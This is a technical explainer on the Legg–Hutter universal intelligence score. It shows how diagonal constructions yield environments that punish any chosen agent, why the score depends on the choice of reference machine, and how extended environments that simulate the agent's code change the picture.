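# Environments that punish a chosen agent, and why universal intelligence scores are relative

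## How can intelligence be scored as an average over environments?

Universal intelligence is a mathematical measure that gives a single score to any agent, whether a program, an animal or a person. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, summarized experts' definitions of human intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their measure averages the agent's performance over every environment that a computer could simulate, giving simpler environments more weight.

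For any agent, however, one can design an environment in which that agent earns little and some other agent earns a lot. The average includes these environments, and how much they lower an agent's score depends on their weights. The weights depend on which universal computer is chosen, out of infinitely many.

### Agents, environments and rewards

The framework comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from a numerical reward. An agent and an environment interact in cycles. In cycle $t$ the agent sends an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$, a number between 0 and 1. The history is the record of everything exchanged so far. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history. In this theory, an agent is its policy, so two programs that work differently inside get the same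 score if they would act alike after every history.

An environment is also a rule, one that fixes the probability of each possible observation and reward given the history and the latest action. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. The guess is the action, the number of heads is the observation and the winnings are the reward. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds, while guessing zero or two wins a quarter each. A more careful player would keep count of the heads in case the coins are biased. An ordinary environment like this one responds only to the actions the agent actually takes, but later work adds extended environments, which can also simulate the agent.

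The reward channel is needed because one cannot explain a goal in words to a dog, let alone to an arbitrary machine. It makes the goal part of the environment, so whoever writes the environment decides what counts as success and can use any computable rule to define it.

Rewards can keep arriving for ever, so a total needs some way of comparing early reward with late. Take one agent that earns 0.9 in every cycle, and another that explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the steady agent leads by 90 to 36. After 1,000 the explorer leads by 936 to 900. The usual remedy is a discount, a sequence of non-negative factors $\gamma_t$ with a finite sum. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ is then the expected discounted reward, divided by the sum of the factors so that it always lies between 0 and 1:

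$$V_\nu^\pi \;=\; \frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\mathbf{E}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma_t\, r_t\Big), \qquad \Gamma=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma_t .$$

With $\gamma_t = 0.95^t$, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 if it is ten cycles away and about 0.004 if it is a hundred cycles away, so the agent effectively plans about 20 cycles ahead. Legg and Hutter did not want a fixed horizon in a definition of intelligence, because for any horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. They dropped the discount and allowed only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) returned to an explicit discount and also allowed environments that may stop at some point. The value stays between 0 and 1 in both versions.

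### Program length as a measure of simplicity

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight, because equal weights would add up to either infinity or zero. Legg and Hutter first restrict the class to environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate. Without that restriction, the class would be uncountable, and no computer could run most of its members as tests. The restricted class still includes random environments, because a fair coin has computable probabilities even though no program predicts its tosses. Its members can be listed as $\mu_1, \mu_2, \mu_3, \ldots$, but the list is still infinite, so the weights must eventually shrink along it. Legg and Hutter give less weight to more complex environments.

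To measure complexity they use programs. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads a string of bits as its program and writes an output. Some Turing machines are universal: with a suitable program they imitate any other Turing machine, much as a laptop can run an interpreter for any programming language. Choose one universal machine $U$ and call it the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ print $x$:

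$$K_U(x) \;=\; \min_p\,\{\ell(p) : U(p)=x\}.$$

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A long irregular string usually has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it. The complexity of an environment is the complexity of its position in the list, written as a string of bits.

The programs must be prefix-free, which means that no program is the beginning of another. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 as an example; anyone reading them from a continuous stream can tell at once where each one ends. For each string $p$, the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion begins with $p$ form an interval of length $2^{-\ell(p)}$. The intervals of prefix-free strings never overlap, so their lengths add up to at most 1, which is Kraft's inequality.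 (For the four codewords, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8, exactly 1.) Weights of the form $2^{-K}$ therefore never add up to more than 1, and one can treat them as probabilities. Every extra bit of program length halves the weight, just as every extra toss halves the chance that a fair coin will produce a given program.

All of this rests on the choice of $U$. The standard reassurance is the invariance theorem. If $U'$ is another universal machine, there is a program $q$ that makes $U'$ imitate $U$. Put $q$ in front of the shortest program for $x$ on $U$, and $U'$ prints $x$ too, at an extra cost of $\ell(q)$ bits. The same argument works in the other direction, so for every $x$

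$$|K_U(x)-K_{U'}(x)| \;\le\; c ,$$

where $c$ depends on the two machines and not on $x$. Legg and Hutter expect $c$ to be small for reasonable machines. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), the working practice in the field has been to regard the choice of machine as largely insignificant and to prove only theorems that hold for all of them.

A constant difference in complexity can greatly change an environment's weight, because a difference of $c$ bits changes the weight by a factor of $2^c$. Ten bits can change it about a thousandfold, and 1,000 bits, which is only 125 bytes of interpreter, can change it by a factor of $2^{1000}$. The theorem sets no upper limit on $c$ that holds for all pairs of machines. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that any one weight can grow by a factor of at most $4^c$, where the larger base allows for rescaling each set of weights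 to add up to exactly 1.

Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that among hypotheses consistent with the data one should prefer the simplest. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the polynomial $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also produces those four numbers and gives 58 next. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they already reward the use of this principle, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward it too, on average. They accept that a sensible agent will sometimes do worse by following it. In one of their examples, a questioner hands over a ten-dollar note after each "yes" but shoots anyone who answers "yes" in the thirteenth round. A less intelligent player might survive because they never noticed the pattern.

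The universal intelligence score weights environments by complexity rather than difficulty. An environment can have a very intricate structure and still give full reward whatever the agent does, so that every policy is optimal in it.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights. This objection reflects an older and broader worry that a prior expresses assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others, and that nothing can justify it absolutely. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, describes this as the establishment view among Bayesians.

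### The score and the agent that maximises it

A universal prior is any assignment of weights $w_\nu$ that gives every environment in the class a positive weight and keeps the sum at or below 1. The usual choice is $w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$. Averaging the environments themselves under these weights produces a single environment, the universal mixture

$$\xi \;=\; \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\nu .$$

Facing $\xi$ is like facing one environment drawn by lot at the start, with the weights as the odds and no announcement of the result. The Legg–Hutter score of a policy is its average value, which is the same thing as its value in the mixture:

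$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) \;=\; \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, V_\nu^\pi \;=\; V_\xi^\pi .$$

In a made-up example, three environments have complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

| Environment | Weight | Value for agent A | Value for agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **0.5** | **0.375** |

Agent B succeeds in two of the three environments but ranks below A, because A's single success is in the simplest one. The ranking depends on the weights, and a different reference machine can change them enough to reverse it.

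AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, writes out its choice of action for an agent that cares about rewards up to some last cycle $m$. In the notation used so far, with $e_t$ for the observation and reward of cycle $t$ together, the action in cycle $t$ is

$$a_t \;=\; \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\;\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}),$$

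where the last factor is the probability that the mixture returns the percepts $e_1,\ldots,e_m$ to the actions $a_1,\ldots,a_m$. Read from the right, the formula runs through every possible future, weighs its total reward by that probability, and assumes the best available action at each later step. Environments that fit the history poorly drop out of the sum as the history grows. Where two actions tie, either will do, so strictly there can be several AIXIs for one mixture.

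An agent can have the highest possible average score and still score poorly in some environments. Suppose that in the three-environment case nothing distinguishes the environments before the first move, and that environment 1 rewards opening with "up" while environments 2 and 3 reward opening with "down". No agent can then get the reward in all three. The highest possible average is A's 0.5, and an agent that achieves it gives up the reward in environments 2 and 3. AIXI makes the same kind of trade-off across infinitely many environments.

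Neither AIXI nor the score is computable, because $K$ is not. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls this the big crux, though it still treats AIXI as the upper bound on intelligence in this sense. Legg and Hutter therefore compare concrete agents by argument, without calculating any scores. Random behaviour does badly because it exploits no regularity, however simple. The chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among a great many, and a machine that only plays chess fails in the others. A simple learner that records which action has brought the best reward after each observation should beat them both. With a memory of the last two cycles, it should do better still, because it could then exploit, for example, an environment that gives a reward whenever the agent switches between two actions. This order is sensible, and Legg and Hutter report,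 without proof, that natural choices of reference machine do not change it much.

### Prediction and action

For an agent that only predicts, the reference machine matters little. Suppose some computable source $\mu$ emits a sequence of bits, and a predictor uses a universal mixture $\xi$ of all such sources to assign a probability to each next bit. The predictions do not affect the sequence. The mixture includes $\mu$ with weight $w_\mu$, so $\xi(x) \ge w_\mu\,\mu(x)$ for every sequence $x$. Let the loss on each bit be the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor assigned to it. Sterkenburg takes logarithms of the inequality and finds that the mixture's total loss exceeds that of $\mu$ by at most $-\log w_\mu$, however long the sequence is. If $w_\mu = 2^{-K(\mu)}$, this bound is $K(\mu)$ bits.

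When the source emits one fixed sequence, the total loss limits the number of mistakes. If the predictor always picks the bit it considers likelier, each wrong guess means it gave the true bit a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least one bit of loss. The total loss is at most $K(\mu)$ bits, so the predictor makes at most $K(\mu)$ mistakes in total. Switching to another reference machine changes $K$ by at most $c$, so it raises this bound by at most $c$ mistakes. The individual predictions can still differ. Sterkenburg notes that for any two of the standard universal predictors, there are sequences on which they never come to agree.

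The argument fails for agents that act, because they see only the consequences of the actions they take. Hutter gives an example with a large number $N$ of possible actions, where one action gives a reward of 1 in every cycle and the others give 0. Naming the right action takes about $\log_2 N$ bits, so the environment's complexity is of that order. An agent that does not know the answer has to try the actions one by one, and for any order it picks, some environment in the class makes it fail $N-1$ times. If the answer is 20 bits long, a predictor would make roughly 20 mistakes and the acting agent about a million. The guarantee for prediction depended on $K$ alone, so the invariance of $K$ applied to it too. Hutter found no useful guarantee in terms of $K$ alone for agents that act, so the invariance of $K$ does not help in the same way.

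In 2003 Hutter described AIXI as depending only slightly on the choice of universal machine. By 2007 Legg and Hutter conceded that changing this machine can alter the relative intelligence of agents, though they hoped the effect would be minor for highly capable ones. More recently, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) states that AIXI may never converge to optimal behaviour under a bad universal prior. That claim rests partly on results by Leike and Hutter, who report in their abstract that no invariance theorem for AIXI is known and say in their introduction that none can exist.

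## Can an environment always be built to punish a given agent?

For every deterministic policy, there is a computable environment that never rewards it but gives some other policy full reward. A policy that acts at random can do somewhat better, but an environment can be built to punish it too. The proof adapts an older argument about prediction.

### A sequence that defeats a given predictor

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap wanted a formula for how strongly any evidence confirms any hypothesis. In 1963 Hilary Putnam argued that no such formula could serve as a "cleverest possible" learning machine. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, reduces Putnam's case to two conditions. The machine must eventually predict well on every sequence that a program could generate, and it must itself be computable. Putnam proved that no machine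 can meet both conditions.

If a computable predictor assigns a probability to each possible next bit, a program can build a sequence one bit at a time by computing these probabilities and writing down a bit that gets at most 1/2. This sequence is computable, and the predictor's logarithmic loss on it grows by at least one bit at every step. A universal mixture has a finite total loss on every computable sequence, so no universal mixture is computable.

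Defenders of universal prediction can answer the objection that the mixture is incomputable by pointing to computable approximations, and the objection that it depends on the reference machine by replying that different mixtures converge as data accumulate. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) uses Putnam's result to argue that these two replies conflict, because every computable approximation fails to converge on some computable sequence.

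Carnap instead objected to one of Putnam's examples, the hypothesis that red occupies the prime-numbered positions in a sequence, saying that no physicist would take such a law seriously. He wanted to consider only laws in which each observation depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. Putnam held that existing scientific methods could establish the prime-number law, so any adequate reconstruction of them had to allow for it. Putnam also thought that scientists escape his argument because they keep proposing new theories and rely on the first one that fits the data. Sterkenburg disagrees because specifying which theories come up, and in what order, produces one more particular method, and no particular method meets both conditions.

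The version that carries over most easily to agents comes from Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). His predictor $p$ is a program that reads the bits so far and always outputs a single guess. The sequence that defeats it is

$$x_1 = 1-p(\lambda), \qquad x_{n+1} = 1-p(x_1x_2\ldots x_n),$$

where $\lambda$ is the empty string. Every guess is wrong. For example, take a predictor that guesses 0 first and afterwards repeats the last bit it saw. The formula gives 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, a pattern that most children could continue.

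A program for this sequence $\omega$ needs only a copy of $p$ and an instruction to flip its output, so $K(\omega) \le K(p) + c$, where $c$ is the same for every predictor. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence.

### How complex must a good predictor be?

Legg asked whether a short program could learn every sequence up to some high level of complexity, where learning means making only finitely many mistakes. Short programs can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a program that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that starts with a long irregular string and then is all zeros.

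Suppose $p$ learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$. It fails on its own flipped sequence, so that sequence must have complexity above $n$. The flipped sequence is at most $c$ bits more complex than $p$, so $K(p) > n - c$.

Legg also shows that about $n + 2\log_2 n$ bits are enough. Among all programs of up to $n$ bits, some number $h$ generate infinite sequences, and the predictor has this number built in. To guess bit $k+1$, it runs all the programs in parallel until $h$ of them have produced $k+1$ bits, then copies that bit from one whose first $k$ bits match the data. For large enough $k$, only the programs with infinite output produce $k+1$ bits, and the bits already seen are enough to identify the right sequence. Most of the predictor's complexity comes from $h$, which takes about $n$ bits to write down.

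Beyond some level of complexity, nobody can prove that such a predictor works. A program could search through all the proofs in some formal system for one showing that a predictor learns every sequence up to complexity $n$, and then print that predictor. This program needs only about $\log_2 n$ bits plus a constant, but if it found such a proof, it would print something with a complexity of at least about $n$. For large $n$ this is a contradiction, so the system contains no such proof, even though the predictors exist. Legg estimates that this limit applies from an $n$ on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine.

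The sequences that defeat a predictor are also common. Belot shows this in *Mechanical Turkeys* with a game in which two players take turns adding blocks of bits to a sequence. The first player wants the predictor to do better than chance on the sequence in the long run. The second player can always prevent this by using each turn to add bits that the predictor gets wrong until its success rate falls below one third. The computable sequences on which a given predictor beats chance therefore form a small class, in the technical sense that this game defines.

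### An environment that contains a copy of the agent

Now let $\pi$ be a computable policy with at least two actions to choose from. Its punishing environment $\nu_\pi$ contains a copy of $\pi$. In each cycle the environment runs the copy on the history $h$ so far, compares the result with the action $a_t$ that the agent actually takes, and returns a fixed observation together with the reward

$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } a_t=\pi(h),\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

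When $\pi$ is the agent, its action matches the copy's in every cycle and it earns nothing. A contrarian policy that always picks an action other than $\pi(h)$ earns 1 in every cycle, the highest possible value. The contrarian is also computable, and its program is only a constant number of bits longer than $\pi$'s.

The environment is computable because its copy of $\pi$ halts with an action for every history. Its program consists of the shortest program for $\pi$ and some fixed code that compares the actions and assigns the reward. Hence $K(\nu_\pi) \le K(\pi)+c$, and under the usual prior the weight of $\nu_\pi$ is at least $2^{-c}\,2^{-K(\pi)}$.

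This is still an ordinary environment, because the copy of $\pi$ is part of its program whichever agent is playing. Any other agent earns 0 in the cycles where it acts as $\pi$ would and 1 in the rest.

Legg expected his results to extend to agents, since an agent has to predict which actions will bring reward. Lattimore and Hutter, in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), use his argument to prove that no computable policy is weakly asymptotically optimal across all computable deterministic environments, given a computable discount. Such a policy may make mistakes, but its average shortfall must approach zero over time. The shortfall at any moment is the best value still available minus the value the policy will get. In $\nu_\pi$ the best available value is always 1 and the value of $\pi$ is always 0, so the shortfall stays at 1.

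### An environment that stores only the first action

Leike and Hutter use a much simpler environment, which stores only the first action of $\pi$. An agent that starts with this action gets reward 0 forever, which they call hell, and an agent that starts with any other action gets reward 1 forever, which they call heaven.

The environment's program stores the agent's first action, so it doesn't need to simulate the agent. Naming one of $k$ actions takes about $\log_2 k$ bits, so with four actions the program needs two bits on top of its fixed code. This construction also works against policies that no program can compute. AIXI is incomputable, but its first action is one of $k$ possibilities, and a short program can store each one. One of these programs punishes AIXI, even if nobody can work out which. Leike and Hutter make the same point about buddy environments, which reward a chosen policy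 and punish those that depart from it.

The simpler environment also punishes every other agent that starts with the same action. If the only actions are "left" and "right", two environments are enough to punish every deterministic agent. One sends agents to hell if they start with "left", and the other if they start with "right".

Under Legg's bounds, a complex enough predictor can learn every sequence up to complexity $n$, because its guesses don't change the sequence and it can recover from early mistakes. An agent in hell cannot recover, so no agent, however complex, does well in both the "left" and the "right" environment.

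Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, however, depends on the simulating environment. Once an agent is in hell, the best value still available is 0, so its shortfall is 0. In $\nu_\pi$, the policy could earn a reward in the next cycle by choosing differently, but it never does.

### Specific environments have less weight

An environment can also store more than one action without storing the whole policy. This extension of Leike and Hutter's construction is derived here. Suppose the environment stores the first $m$ actions that $\pi$ takes when every observation and reward so far has been 0. It gives a reward of 0 in each cycle while the agent follows the list. If the agent departs from the list, it gets a reward of 1 in that cycle and every later one. If it completes the list, it gets 0 forever.

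If there are two possible actions and the list has no pattern, each stored action takes about one bit. The table leaves out the fixed code and the few bits that mark the end of the list.

| What the environment stores | Approximate cost in bits | Approximate factor in the weight | Which behaviour it punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 1 | 1/2 | 1 in 2 possible openings |
| First 10 actions | 10 | 1/1,000 | 1 in 1,024 possible openings |
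| First 20 actions | 20 | 1/1,000,000 | 1 in 1,048,576 possible openings |
| All of $\pi$ | $K(\pi)$ | $2^{-K(\pi)}$ | Any action that $\pi$ would take after the same history |

Each extra action on the list halves both the share of openings that the environment punishes and the environment's weight. A longer list can also leave less reward for other agents. With the discount $0.95^t$, an agent that first departs from the list at the tenth action has already lost nine cycles of reward, so its value is about 0.63.

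An environment that punishes a specific policy can have a shorter program if the policy follows a pattern. The simulating environment for "always go left" only has to reward every action other than "left", so its program is very short. But if the shortest program for a policy takes up a megabyte, the simulating environment could need a program of about 8 million bits. A punishing environment can lower an agent's score by at most the environment's weight, so this one would hardly matter unless the reference machine gave it a short program. The first-action environments have short programs on any machine that can express them easily, and their weight does not fall as the agent gets more complex.

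### Agents that choose at random

If a policy is randomized, the environment cannot compute its next action, but it can usually compute the probability of each action. Legg handles random predictors by continuing the sequence with whichever bit the predictor is less likely to guess. The predictor is then right no more than about half the time.

The same idea works for an agent with $k$ actions. After each history, the environment gives reward 1 for the action that $\pi$ is least likely to take and 0 for the others. The smallest of $k$ probabilities is at most $1/k$, so the expected reward of $\pi$ is at most $1/k$ per cycle. An agent that always takes the rewarded action gets 1 per cycle. The environment can compute the probabilities only to finite precision, which adds a margin to the bound, but more computation can make this margin arbitrarily small.

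For example, suppose an agent chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the environment gives a reward of 1 only for the least likely action. The agent receives 0.1 per cycle on average. If it chose evenly among the three, it would receive 1/3, the most any policy with three actions can get from an environment built against it in this way. The environment must reward only one action, because if it rewarded every action except the most likely, an agent choosing evenly among four actions would receive 3/4.

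The first-action environment also has a version for random policies. It sends the agent to heaven only if the agent chooses the opening that $\pi$ is least likely to choose, so the expected value of $\pi$ is again at most $1/k$. The environment stores this opening instead of computing probabilities, so it also works for incomputable random policies.

Lattimore and Hutter note that their theorem does not rule out a computable policy that uses randomness. The environment that rewards the least likely action does rule out such a policy if the policy's probabilities are computable, because the shortfall then stays close to $1-1/k$ or above it. This result is a further derivation, not part of their theorem.

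The randomness has to be genuine. Hibbard (2008), in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, studies a game between a predictor and an evader. In every round both choose a bit at the same time, having seen each other's earlier choices. The predictor wins if the bits match; otherwise the evader wins. A player that chooses truly at random wins half the rounds on average against any opponent. But a pseudo-random generator is a program, so an opponent with enough computing power can learn to reproduce its output.

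Hibbard also ran software experiments in which both players learned from lookup tables. A player's table grew after winning a round and shrank after losing one. Over a broad range of settings, one side eventually took all the computing resources and kept them. When he made random choices more frequent, neither side could take and keep all the resources.

### Agents that simulate their environment

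An agent with access to the environment's program might try to predict which action will be rewarded by simulating the environment. The simulated environment contains a copy of the agent, which simulates the environment again, and so on. If nothing stops this regress, the agent never acts, so it is not a policy, which must give an action for every history.

Suppose instead that the agent gives up after a thousand levels and goes left. The copy inside the environment does the same, so the environment gives a reward of 0 for going left. More computing power does not help, because $\pi$ could earn the reward only by taking an action other than the one it takes. A more powerful agent may do well in the environment that punishes $\pi$, but a different environment punishes that agent.

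Hibbard proves that in his game a player with enough computing power to simulate all its possible opponents eventually wins every round. Building a punishing environment is easier, because the designer writes it for one known agent and the theory puts no limit on its running time.

A predictor can benefit from sometimes giving no answer. Belot describes a machine, due to Podnieks, whose share of failed predictions shrinks to zero on every computable sequence. The machine searches a slowly growing list of programs for one that reproduces the data so far and then outputs another bit, which becomes its guess. On some inputs the search never ends. A program that tries to flip all of the machine's guesses must eventually wait forever for one, because otherwise it would generate a computable sequence on which the machine was always wrong. An agent in the standard framework cannot withhold its answer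 this way, because it must act in every cycle.

A computable environment cannot simulate an incomputable agent such as AIXI. But the diagonal argument works again if the environment gets the same extra power as the agent. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program will ever halt. Sterkenburg shows that when predictors have an oracle for the halting question, the original argument still holds for sequences generated with the same oracle. He adds that stronger oracles do not help the predictors at any level of the standard hierarchy of incomputable problems. A computable environment cannot use these sequences against AIXI because they are incomputable, but it can still punish AIXI for its first action.

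*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) avoids the regress with a reflective oracle, which can answer questions about programs that use the same oracle. The oracle sometimes answers at random, which keeps its answers consistent when any definite answer would make itself false. Every environment in the paper's class has an optimal policy that is computable with the oracle, though this policy may act at random. Deterministic optimal policies also exist, but they are typically not computable even with the oracle. An agent can therefore escape the regress by randomising, but an environment with the same oracle can still reward only the agent's less likely action.

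### Each agent has its own punishing environment

None of these constructions gives a single environment that punishes all agents. There is a computable environment that gives a reward of 0 whatever the agent does, but no agent could do better there, so we can't judge an agent by its low reward in it.

Having a punishing environment does not make $\pi$ worse than other agents. Its contrarian earns full reward in $\nu_\pi$ but has a punishing environment too, and the bound on that environment's complexity is higher by only a constant. If the two first-action environments for "left" and "right" have equal weights, they add the same amount to every deterministic agent's score, because each such agent earns 0 in one and 1 in the other. But if the environment that punishes "left" has a program three bits shorter, its weight is eight times as large. With weights of 0.08 and 0.01, for example, agents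 that open with "right" get 0.08 from the pair and agents that open with "left" get 0.01.

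## What changes when the environment can run the agent's code?

The environment that simulates $\pi$ contains the same copy of $\pi$ no matter which agent is playing. An environment could instead receive the program of whichever agent is playing and run it. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) call this an extended environment in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*. For example, an ordinary obstacle course might raise spikes when a runner steps on a certain button, while an extended one has no button and raises the spikes if the runner would have stepped on one if there had been one.

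### A score that includes hypothetical behaviour

An extended environment $\mu$ takes the agent as an extra input. With $x_i$ for the $i$-th percept (an observation and a reward) and $y_i$ for the $i$-th action, the interaction runs as follows:

$$x_{n+1}=\mu(\pi,\;x_1y_1\ldots x_ny_n), \qquad y_{n+1}=\pi(x_1y_1\ldots x_{n+1}).$$

In this version, the agent receives a percept before its first action, and both the agent and the environment are deterministic. The agent is still a function from histories to actions, so any ordinary agent can interact with these extended environments. An ordinary environment is an extended environment that doesn't use $\pi$, so the extended class includes all the punishing environments described so far.

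An ordinary environment cannot achieve the same just by rewinding, which would mean letting the agent go left, recording what it does next, restoring everything and then sending it right. Alexander and colleagues point out that the agent would remember the first run. Its history would then include both runs, and a policy can respond differently to a longer history. Resetting the agent's memory as well would solve this, but that amounts to running a fresh copy of the agent. Rewinding also cannot show what an agent would do after an action it never takes, because an environment cannot force an action. An extended environment can find this out by running the agent's program on an invented history.

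The new score has the same form as the Legg–Hutter score. Here $V_\mu^\pi$ is the plain sum of the rewards, without a discount. An extended environment is well-behaved if this sum exists and lies between −1 and 1 for every computable agent. The universal self-reflection intelligence of $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon_{ext}(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi ,$$

where the sum runs over all well-behaved computable extended environments. Only computable agents have a score, because the environment needs a program to run. To include AIXI, one would have to give the machines an oracle.

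Alexander and colleagues explain the name with a game whose rules depend on the contents of a box. Players may look inside without penalty, and those who look have an advantage. In an extended environment the rules depend on the agent, so an agent that can work out its own hypothetical behaviour should do better on average. They argue this informally, without proof.

### Two agents that act alike and score differently

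A history is possible for an agent if every action in it is the one the agent would have taken at that point. Two agents are traditionally equivalent if they choose the same action after every history that is possible for the first agent. The order of the agents does not matter, because they take the same actions until they first disagree, so any history possible for one up to that point is also possible for the other. In an ordinary environment, traditionally equivalent agents produce the same run and therefore get the same Legg–Hutter score.

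In an extended environment they can get different rewards. Alexander and colleagues prove this in their Proposition 6 with an environment that first runs the agent on an invented history, in which the agent received a reward of 0, went right and received 0 again. If the agent would go left next, its first real reward is 1; otherwise it is 0. All later rewards are 0.

The first agent in the proof always goes left. The second also goes left, except after the invented history, when it goes right. Both agents go left after a first reward of 0, so neither can reach the invented history, and they are traditionally equivalent.

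| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action after every history it can reach | left | left |
| Action after the invented history | left | right |
| Total reward | 1 | 0 |

Other environments could still cancel this difference and make the agents' overall scores equal. The second part of the proposition rules this out by using a reference machine that gives this environment almost all the weight. In one such machine, the one-bit program 0 stands for this environment, and every other program is 111 followed by a program for some standard universal machine. The new machine is still universal, and its programs are still prefix-free.

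The environment now has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together have at most 1/8. Each agent's total lies between −1 and 1, so the two totals differ by at most 2 in any other environment. The other environments can therefore change the gap by at most 1/4, which leaves Agent 1 ahead by at least 1/4. If the program 0 instead stood for an environment that gave a reward of 1 for going right after the invented history, Agent 2 would be ahead by at least 1/4.

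Alexander and colleagues call such a machine unreasonable. They expect that a high score on a reasonable machine would also require an agent to consider what it would do after an action it never takes. The proposition shows only that some pair of equivalent agents gets different scores on some reference machine.

### A rule that punishes every agent equally

Suppose an environment can run any agent's code. In each cycle, it runs the agent on the current history and gives a reward of 0 if the agent's action equals the simulated action, and 1 otherwise. Such an environment might seem able to punish all agents at once. The effect of this rule is derived here from the definitions and is not a result from the paper.

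A deterministic agent's action always equals the simulated action, because both are $\pi(h)$. Every deterministic agent therefore earns 0. Even the contrarian, which earned 1 in every cycle of $\nu_\pi$, earns 0 here because the environment compares its action with that of a copy of itself instead of a copy of $\pi$.

The environment adds 0 to every deterministic agent's score, so it cannot change their ranking, whatever its weight. It is not a punishing environment in the sense used so far, because no other deterministic agent does better in it. The opposite rule, which gives a single reward of 1 for a match in the first cycle, doesn't change the ranking either, because it adds the same amount to every score.

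An ordinary environment can distinguish deterministic agents only by the actions they take, but an extended one can also distinguish them by what they would do in other histories. In one of Alexander and colleagues' examples, the agent gets a reward of 1 if it acts as it would have acted had all past rewards been 0, and −1 otherwise. An agent that always goes left passes every time, while one that learns from its rewards will usually fail at some point. The environment contains no description of any particular agent, so a short program can punish a large group of agents, however complex they are.

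The environment can instead store a description of one target and compare the player's hypothetical responses with the target's. The program must then be long enough to hold the description, so its weight falls as the target gets more complex, as it does for $\nu_\pi$.

The rule that compares an agent with itself favours agents that choose at random, if the copy makes its own random choices. If an agent takes action $i$ with probability $p_i$, its action differs from the copy's with probability $1-\sum_i p_i^2$. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the agent earns 0.46 per cycle on average. With an even choice among three actions, it earns about 0.67. In their software library, Alexander and colleagues assume that copies with the same training act identically within a run, and suggest that the copies could do this by reading from a shared list of random numbers generated in advance. Under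 that assumption, the rule gives these agents 0 as well.

### Behaviour and source text

An environment that receives a program could also inspect its text. It might punish every program over a megabyte, or every program that contains a certain comment. Alexander and colleagues' definition of a computable extended environment rules this out. It requires a computable function $\hat\mu$ such that

$$\hat\mu(\hat\pi,h)=\mu(\pi,h)$$

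for every computable agent $\pi$, every history $h$ and every program $\hat\pi$ that computes $\pi$. The right-hand side depends only on the policy, so all programs for one policy must lead to the same output. Anyone can make a program longer by adding useless lines without changing its policy, and the environment must treat the longer version like the original.

*Semantics vs. Syntax vs. Computations* (Royer, 1994) calls a procedure "extensional" if it uses a program only for its input and output behaviour. A procedure that runs program number $p$ on an input and returns the result is extensional. If it also adds $p$ to the result, it is no longer extensional, because two programs with the same behaviour have different numbers.

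One of Alexander and colleagues' examples does not clearly meet this condition. In it, the environment rewards an agent for acting as it would with half its learning rate, which controls how strongly new experience changes the agent's behaviour. Suppose one program reads its learning rate from a setting, while another has the same rate written into its formulas and does not use the setting. Both compute the same policy, but halving the setting changes only the first. The environment could then reward one program and punish the other for the same behaviour. Alexander and colleagues are deliberately vague about what changing an agent's learning rate means in general, so the example is informal.

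### How much of an agent can one output depend on?

A reward rule can depend only on the agent's policy and still be impossible for a computable environment to follow. Suppose the first reward is 0 for an agent that goes left after every possible history and 1 for any other agent. For any computable environment meant to follow this rule, one could write an agent that gets the wrong first reward.

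The recursion theorem, a standard result, allows the agent to contain its own program text. The agent also has a numbered list of all possible histories. After history number $n$, it runs the environment on its own program for $n$ steps. If this produces a first reward of 0, the agent goes right. Otherwise it goes left. The agent always halts, because it runs the environment for a limited number of steps, so the environment must eventually produce a first reward for it. If this reward is 0, the agent goes right for every history from some point in the list onward, so the reward should have been 1. If the reward is 1, the agent goes left for every history, so the reward should have been 0.

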